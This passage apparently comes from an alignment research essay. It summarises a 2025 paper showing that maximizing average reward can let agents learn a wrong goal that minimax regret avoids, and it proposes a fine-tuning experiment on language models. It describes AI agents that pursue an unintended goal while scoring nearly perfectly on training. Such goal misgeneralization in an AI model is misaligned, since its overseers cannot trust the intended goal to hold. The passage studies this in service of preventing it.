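*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points to another difficulty with mixing. Suppose 1% of training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal still averages 0.99, so training that gets within 1% of the best average can produce such an agent. Its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is 1 on the levels that separate the two goals. The paper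 proves that approximately maximizing average reward can allow goal misgeneralization and that minimizing the worst-case regret does not. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

The replay loss is also an average over many texts, so if only a few of them bear on the difference between two goals, those few contribute little to it, even when there is enough replay to prevent forgetting. A direct test would be to fine-tune a language model, with and without replayed web text, on examples that fit both an intended rule and a simpler unintended one. The two resulting models would be matched for accuracy on cases where the rules agree, then compared on cases where they disagree.
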